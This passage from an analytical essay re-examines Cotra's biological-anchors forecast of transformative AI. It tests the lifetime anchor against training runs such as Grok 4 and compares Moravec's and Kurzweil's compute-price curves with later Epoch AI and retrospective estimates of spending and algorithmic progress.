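He acknowledged that he needed a more representative sample. He left out most of the liver's functions because scientists don't understand them well enough to copy. He also noted that an artificial organ a hundred times less efficient than the natural one is often useless, so nobody builds it. A list of devices that people have built will therefore tend to omit the cases where engineers do worst. AI Impacts planned a more systematic study of how efficient engineers' first solutions are when they match evolution's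 best, and how long engineers take to improve on them.

Cotra needed to know how much ability a machine gets from each FLOP compared with a brain, and a better sample of the same kind would still not measure that. The table's V100 row comes closest, but it measures how much energy a chip uses per FLOP, and Christiano had to assume a figure for the brain's FLOP/s to calculate it. Applying the results for kidneys and cameras to algorithms also requires assuming that engineers trail nature by a similar factor in very different fields, but the table's results range from ten times better than nature to 10,000 times worse.

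If Cotra had set the allowance at a factor of 1,000 instead of ten, the training totals in her neural network anchors would have been about 4,000 times higher. According to Epoch AI, the comparison with other technologies was also one reason to think the lifetime anchor was too low.

### Present training runs against the lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the easiest part of Cotra's report to test, because developers have now passed its unadjusted figure of 10^24 FLOP. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander noted that this figure was only a little more than GPT-3 had used. He wrote that if that much computation were enough, OpenAI should have reached human-level AI by accident while making a prototype of GPT-4.

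Training runs have passed the estimated computation of a brain over 32 years without producing brain-level ability. Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's 2025 data put xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the estimate for the brain. Underestimating the brain can't easily explain the failure. Even at the top of Carlsmith's range, 10^17 FLOP per second, a brain would do 10^26 FLOP in 32 years (about 10^9 seconds), a fifth of Grok 4's total.

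Cotra expected this and raised the anchor's median to 10^27 and then 10^28. These figures assume the algorithms of 2020, so the fair comparison is with effective compute, meaning computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since then. Grok 4 came out five years after her draft. Her halving time for algorithms was two to three years, while Epoch AI's figures, as Alexander gives them in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, make training three times as efficient each year:

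at Cotra's rate: 5 × 10^26 × 2^(5/2.5) = 2 × 10^27 FLOP

at Epoch AI's rate: 5 × 10^26 × 3^5 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

| Median with 2020 algorithms | Grok 4 in raw FLOP | Effective, Cotra's rate | Effective, Epoch AI's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, first increase: 10^27 | Half | 2 times | 120 times |
| Lifetime, final: 10^28 | 1/20 | 1/5 | 12 times |
| Short horizon: 10^31 | 1/20,000 | 1/5,000 | About 1/80 |
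| Medium horizon: 3 × 10^34 | 1/60 million | 1/15 million | 1/250,000 |

The right-hand column is quite uncertain. If the yearly gain were twofold instead of threefold, Grok 4's effective compute would be 1.6 × 10^28, and if it were fourfold, 5 × 10^29. Both figures are above the final lifetime median and below the short-horizon one. The gain also depends on the task, and nobody can measure it for transformative AI. Grok 4's raw compute is itself an estimate, and later models may have used more.

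Cotra described transformative AI to Filan as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Nothing like that has happened. If Epoch AI's rate is about right, a model has passed the adjusted lifetime median by a factor of about ten without being transformative. This counts against the lifetime anchor, but not heavily against the report, because Cotra gave that anchor only 5% of the weight and half of the anchor's probability lies above its median.

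In a sense, nobody has tried what the lifetime anchor describes, which is training a very large network in a short time, as happens in a child. GPT-3 was a small network trained on a huge amount of text. It has about 10^11 parameters, so at two FLOP per parameter per word and about four words a second, it does roughly 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, a thousandth of Cotra's brain estimate. A person would need 3,000 years, or 10^11 seconds, to read its training text. Multiplying the two figures gives 10^23 FLOP, which matches its reported training total. A model that ran at 10^15 FLOP per subjective second would have used the same amount of computation in about three years of experience.

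The computation used to train Grok 4 could have run that brain-sized model through about 16,000 years of experience, ignoring the extra computation needed to learn from each input. So a developer could now test the lifetime anchor much more directly, though it would have to find a training method that lets the model learn as much from each year of experience as a child does.

### How much computation models need to run

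The compute used to run a model is more directly relevant to Moravec's version of the premise, but outsiders can't calculate it exactly because the companies behind the leading models mostly don't publish parameter counts. To reach 10^15 FLOP/s at human reading speed, a language model would have to use about 10^14 parameters for each word, a thousand times as many as GPT-3 has.

A rate per second also doesn't account for how long a model reasons before it answers. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a person's brain does 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, which is enough for a model of GPT-3's size to write about 18 million words. A model running at a thousandth of the brain's rate could still use more computation than a person on the same problem if it wrote enough intermediate steps.

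For vision, a forum post called *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* compares an image model with 280 million neurons in the visual cortex. The model uses 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP per image and handles ten images a second. The whole brain has about 307 times as many neurons, so:

307 × 2.6 × 10^12 × 10 ≈ 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s

This is close to Cotra's 10^16, but the post also acknowledges that the visual cortex does much more than classify still images.

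If we instead start from Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain, those 280 million neurons account for about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and the image model uses about eight times as much computation as they do. In the bee comparison, the model used a thousandth as much as the bee's brain. The two attempts to measure the same kind of ability therefore differ by a factor of about 8,000.

### The uneven profile

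These comparisons amount to estimates of k, the ratio between the computation a machine needs and the computation a brain does:

| Ability | Machine | Estimate of k |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | Desktop computer | Less than 10^-15 |
| Champion chess | Deep Blue | 1/30 |
| Champion chess | Stockfish 8 on a 1994 chip | Less than 1/3,000,000 |
| Recognising categories of picture | 2019 model, compared with a bee | 1/1,000 |
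| Recognising images | Image model, compared with human visual cortex | 8 |
| Living as a mouse does | None by 2022 | Unknown |

No single value of k fits, because k depends on the task and, as the two chess rows show, on how good the software is. A machine can therefore be far above brain level on one task and far below it on another. This counts against the strong form of the premise but not the weak form, which requires only that some program would do each job.

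Recent systems are uneven in a similar way. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure beyond 16 hours. These are mostly software tasks, so a high score is little evidence that a model could run a company, and no evidence that it could control a body as well as a mouse does.

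In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written when the best models couldn't yet complete day-long tasks, Alexander concluded that METR's results ruled out Cotra's short-horizon anchor, because AI could already do most tasks that take people seconds and that hadn't been enough for transformative AI. But Cotra's horizon describes how a model is trained, while METR's describes the length of the tasks it can complete. A model trained mainly to predict the next word may still be able to complete tasks that take people hours. If so, METR's results make the short-horizon anchor more plausible, because they suggest that long tasks don't always require long horizons in training.

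The gaps are a bigger problem for Moravec than for Cotra. He wanted machines that match people at everything, so a robot that can't do what a mouse does is a serious failure for him. Cotra had in mind something like a virtual worker who could do remote jobs about as well and as cheaply as a person. She thought such a worker would be enough for transformative AI but not strictly necessary, and that a transformative model could be superhuman at some things and have gaps in others. Her k therefore has to be reasonable only for work that would speed up the economy, and the comparisons with bees and kidneys don't show what k is for that work.

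## Computing prices, spending and software progress

To turn a computing requirement into a date, a forecaster has to estimate how much computation people will be able to buy in each future year. Moravec and Kurzweil relied on one trend, the falling price of computing. Cotra also used trends in spending and software progress, and her forecast was least accurate for the trend she had researched least.

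### The price curves

Moravec drew his first chart in 1974. It showed the cost of a transistor falling from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970, which is a halving about every eighteen months. In 1998 Moravec plotted 150 computers built since 1900 by how much computing $1,000 would buy. On a scale where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, his data curved upwards:

| Period | Growth in computing per dollar | Doubling time |
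|---|---|---|
| 1900 to 1940 | A thousandfold | About 4 years |
| 1940 to 1980 | A millionfold | 2 years |
| 1980s | Not given | 18 months |
| Late 1990s | Not given | 12 months |

The forecast depends on which part of this curve one extends. By Moravec's figures, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS of computing power in 1990, and matching a brain would take 100 million MIPS, so the computing power that $1,000 buys would have to double 26.6 times. That would take until 2017 at the most recent rate, 2030 at the rate of the 1980s, and 2043 at the post-war rate. Moravec's own date, the 2020s, assumes that something close to the recent pace would last another three decades.

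Moravec defended this mainly with history. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that heat, leaking signals and stray impurities would soon stop progress. But research laboratories already had solutions, which manufacturers paid to develop once they needed them, and progress then sped up. He thought the similar worries of 1996 would pass too, and he described devices that might replace the transistor, including some that work better as they get smaller.

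Kurzweil drew a similar curve and attributed it to a succession of technologies, from electromechanical calculators through vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. Progress in each technology slows as it nears its limits, but by then another has taken over.

Both arguments give some reason to expect that engineers will get past the next obstacle, but they are much weaker evidence of how fast computing will improve. The curve will keep bending upwards only if each new technology improves faster than the one before it, and engineers' success with past obstacles doesn't show that this will happen.

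### When chips stopped getting faster

Until the mid-2000s, engineers could shrink a transistor and run it faster without producing much more heat. When this stopped working, processor speeds levelled off at a few billion cycles a second. Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip, so they used them for extra processors that work side by side. These extra processors do little for a program whose steps must run in order, but they suit neural networks well. AI researchers moved to graphics processing units (GPUs), which have thousands of small processors.

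AI Impacts found that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over a quarter of a century, or doubled every 1.2 years. Between 2011 and 2017 the rate was slower, but not slowing further. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, an Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the GPUs that AI researchers typically use and 2.95 years for the fastest GPUs. Epoch AI measured ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so its figures leave out the gains from less precise arithmetic, which AI training increasingly uses.

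A thousandfold improvement takes ten years at Moravec's rate for the late 1990s and 25 years at Epoch AI's rate. Yet his predicted date for a $1,000 computer was fairly accurate. Computing power doubled about 26 times in the 32 years between the 1 MIPS machine of 1990 and the RTX 4090 of 2022, or once every 1.2 years, if an instruction counts as a FLOP. The switch from ordinary processors to GPUs must have made up for much of the slowdown.

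This slightly supports Kurzweil's explanation, which *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* defends at more length. A curve fitted to the whole record since 1900 gives a present doubling time of 0.93 years, less than half of what recent studies measured. The post attributes the difference to those studies covering only the GPU, a single maturing technology. If so, price-performance should grow faster when something replaces the GPU. Nobody knows when that will happen, so the long-run curve is unreliable for predicting growth in any particular decade.

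### Cotra's three trends

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, the rate that Epoch AI later measured, rather than fall at its old pace again.

Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. That sum would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP, then grow with the economy at 3% a year. The growing budget was new, since Moravec's was fixed. It matters a great deal because, while spending doubles every two years, it adds more computation each year than her falling prices do.

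Her trend in algorithmic progress was new too. Her predecessors hadn't estimated how fast better software would reduce the amount of computing required. Cotra gave each anchor its own rate and also a limit on the total improvement after 2020:

| Anchor | Requirement halves every | Most it can fall by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100 times |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100 times |
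| Genome | 3 years | 1,000 times |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000 times |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000 times |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000 times |

Her assumptions about price and spending can now be checked. At her 2020 price, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. Two halvings by 2025 make that 4 × 10^17, so a $1 billion run would use:

10^9 dollars × 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10^26 FLOP

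Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model, is 5 × 10^26. The forecast was remarkably close for one made five years earlier, though this may be partly because two errors offset each other. A comment under Crox's review, discussed below, cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4.5, another large 2025 model, cost only about $400 million to train.

Other forecasters did much worse on spending. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) gave a median of $35 million for the most expensive training run by 2024. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts their forecasts into Cotra's model and gets a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the same people gave 3.75%, so they either rejected her model or hadn't thought through what their inputs implied.

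Spending has kept growing quickly since then. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Most of a budget like this goes to experiments and serving customers, so it isn't directly comparable to Cotra's figure for a single training run.

### The part she researched least

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that she spent most of her time on how much computation a transformative model would need in 2020 and relatively little on how prices, spending and algorithms would change. In a passage that Alexander quotes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she acknowledged that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component.

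Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which they summarised in OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*. They trained later image models only until they matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a program that made a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. By 2019 this took 44 times less computation than AlexNet had needed, a halving about every sixteen months. Moore's law would have cut the cost by a factor of 11 over the same period. Cotra also noted their evidence on linear programming, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The time commercial software needed to solve these problems on fixed hardware had halved every thirteen months for 21 years.

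The only other systematic study Cotra knew of was Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. She did not examine it in detail because most of it predated the deep learning boom and its results were hard to convert into halving times. Christiano, who knew the study, told her it suggested a halving time of 13 to 36 months.

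Cotra's first reason was fair, since AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress*, a summary of Grace's results, warns that it had not been updated since 2013 and that machine learning had advanced faster afterwards. But this faster progress also suggested that the old rates were too slow, and Cotra assumed even slower ones. She thought that researchers make unusually fast progress on narrow problems with clear scores. Nobody could work directly on reducing the computation needed to train a transformative model, since nobody had trained one, and such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She therefore lengthened the halving times to between two and three and a half years, and told readers that many of them would want to change the numbers.

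### What the reviews found

Alexander's retrospective takes its numbers from a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data. By Alexander's account, effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, while Cotra had expected 3.6. He thinks she came close on spending and price but left out a third source of growth, longer training runs. Her largest error was on algorithmic progress, which improved by a factor of about 3 a year, while she had expected 1.3.

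Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, reviewed a different model, which Davidson (2023) presented in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Davidson built on Cotra's work but let research spending, and AI's own contribution to research, determine how fast hardware and software improve. Crox compares growth of about 2.5 times a year in that model with about 12 times in Epoch AI's data, which combines a four- to fivefold rise in raw computation with a threefold gain from algorithms.

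The 1.3 is also Davidson's number. Cotra's halving times amount to between 1.2 and 1.4 a year, with 1.4 for the medium-horizon anchor, so it's a fair summary of hers. The 3.6 is harder to reproduce. Cotra's rates after 2025 give:

1.32 (price) × 1.41 (spending) × 1.2 to 1.4 (algorithms) ≈ 2.3 to 2.6 times a year

This agrees with Crox. Alexander's higher figure might include the faster growth in spending that Cotra expected before 2025, but he also gives 3.6 as Epoch AI's figure for raw computation alone, so the higher figure could be a mistake.

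To see how much the growth rate matters, take the gap of twelve orders of magnitude between GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP and 10^35, the figure to which *Davidson on takeoff speeds* rounds Cotra's median requirement. The time to cross it is 12 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth:

| Source | Expected growth a year | Years to cross | Measured growth a year | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 3.6 times | 22 | 10.7 times | 12 |
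| Crox | 2.5 times | 30 | 12 times | 11 |

Alexander also says that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. By Crox's own account, however, Epoch AI's measured growth rates only move the date at which AI could automate the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. Roughly half of the move to about 2030 came from lowering the computation required from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. Crox based this reduction on his estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He calls the reduction the more debatable of his two changes and admits that the true share might be 0.25% or 15%.

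### How fast software improves

Epoch AI's threefold figure is itself an estimate, and others are well below it:

| Estimate | Task | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | A transformative model | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| Christiano's reading of Grace | Six fields of software | 1.3 to 1.9 times |
| Crox's conservative scenario | The largest AI models | 1.5 times |
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet | 1.7 times |
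| Hernandez and Brown | Linear programming | 1.9 times |
| Epoch AI | The largest AI models | 3 times |

Cotra's downward adjustment therefore explains less than a third of her error, measured in orders of magnitude. Even the unadjusted AlexNet rate would have left her far below Epoch AI's figure. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become easy and researchers had already found most of the improvements for that task, while many more remained to be found at the frontier. He cites later research in which the apparent speed of progress varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task.

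Three may be too high. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reviews individual improvements to language models and finds that many were small. Splitting a model into specialised parts, only some of which run for each word, cut the computing needed by a factor of two or three. Five other well-known changes together cut it by a factor of less than 1.5. With another factor of two for tricks that nobody had measured, the total is 6 to 9, or about two years' progress at Epoch AI's rate. The review also has other categories, such as methods for handling long texts. Crox adds that some improvements only tune one family of models and don't carry over to the next.

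Other evidence suggests that software progress may be faster. The transformer, the design behind current language models, does better than older designs at large scale but worse at small scale, so tests on small models can understate its value. Crox also thought that training models to reason at length before answering might raise the rate to ten times a year or more.

The transformer example suggests that better algorithms might not act like a fixed multiple of computation. But for image models, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* supports treating most algorithmic improvement as such a multiple. It attributes about 45% of their progress to better algorithms and 45% to more computation, and more than three-quarters of the algorithmic part came from using computation more effectively.

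### The ceiling on software progress

The retrospectives pay little attention to Cotra's limits on total software improvement, but these limits affect her date as much as the rate of improvement does. She allowed the medium-horizon anchor a thousandfold improvement by 2100. If software improved threefold each year, it would reach that limit in a little over six years.

The table shows roughly when the largest project could afford that anchor's median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP, using Cotra's trends for price and spending. It varies only the rate of algorithmic progress and whether that progress has a limit.

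| Algorithmic progress | Limit | Year affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 2 years (Cotra) | 1,000 times | 2044 |
| Threefold a year (Epoch AI) | 1,000 times | 2044 |
| Halving every 2 years | None | 2042 |
| Halving every 16 months (AlexNet) | None | 2039 |
| Threefold a year | None | 2032 |

With the limit in place, even Epoch AI's faster rate leaves the date at 2044, because software reaches the limit of a thousandfold improvement before then at either rate. After that, the date depends only on cheaper chips and bigger budgets. Cotra's published median was several years later than 2044, partly because she had the gains slow gradually as they approached the limit, so a faster rate would have brought her date forward somewhat. But Alexander's claim that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close is right only if the correction also removes the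 limit.

Hobbhahn, who had already guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, criticised her for using single values for the halving times. She had spread her estimate of the computing requirement over more than twenty orders of magnitude, but she allowed no uncertainty in the trends that determined when it would be met. The report therefore gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as 2030. Nostalgebraist, a blogger who thought the forecast mostly restated Moore's law, had also noticed the problem with algorithms, but mentioned it almost in passing.

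### Cotra's changing median

Cotra revised her 2020 forecast well before the retrospectives, in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). Her median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2040, as Stein-Perlman reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (2022). She gave about a 15% chance that it would arrive by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

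A reader counted about five changes in her update that brought the date forward, and none simply corrected the software trend by raising the rate of algorithmic progress. Other findings pointed to a later date. One commenter thought she had left out the Chinchilla study's finding, from DeepMind, that training data should grow in proportion to a model's size. Including it would raise the computing requirement in her neural network anchors.

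Cotra's later statements concern nearer and narrower milestones. In a forum exchange, she gave dates that imply even odds by 2031 or 2032 of an event that a reader in the thread considered substantially weaker than transformative AI. In early 2026, Cotra, by then at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software engineering forecasts from that January already felt much too conservative. Those forecasts were for 2026, so they don't give a new median for transformative AI.

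### Knowledge as the missing factor

The history since 2020 fits Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody knew how much computing AI takes at each level of knowledge. Cotra was nearly right about how much computation money would buy, but she greatly underestimated how fast new knowledge would reduce the amount needed. More careful reading wouldn't have corrected this, because the best published rates of software progress in 2020 were also much too low. Yudkowsky also expected AI before 2050 even if current methods would take longer, since researchers would then look for better ones. He has since called his essay clearly correct in retrospect.

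But he had expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant, and so far, treating growing knowledge as a steady reduction in the computation needed has worked fairly well. Epoch AI expresses the improvement since 2020 as a yearly multiple, though others dispute its size, and most of the progress has come from scaling up and refining methods that Cotra already had in mind. A defender can point out that her model gives 2032 with Epoch AI's multiple and no ceiling.

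Kokotajlo came to a similar answer much earlier. Soon after Cotra released her spreadsheet, he changed each input to the value he believed and got a median of about 2030. Defenders see this as a sound model working properly with better inputs. Yudkowsky asked why anyone who can get 2030 or 2050 equally well from the same method shouldn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo answered that using the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

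The defenders' case also depends on a compute requirement that better trend data can't confirm. Alexander says the corrected model gives the right answer, by which he means that 2030 matches what people in the field now expect. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody has tested the requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP, and Crox changed his own requirement by nearly four orders of magnitude based on one rough percentage. If the measured trend continues, the largest training run will reach Cotra's figure in about 2032, using some 4 × 10^28 raw FLOP. That is just short of the 10^29 at which Crox expected the supply of energy to become a constraint.
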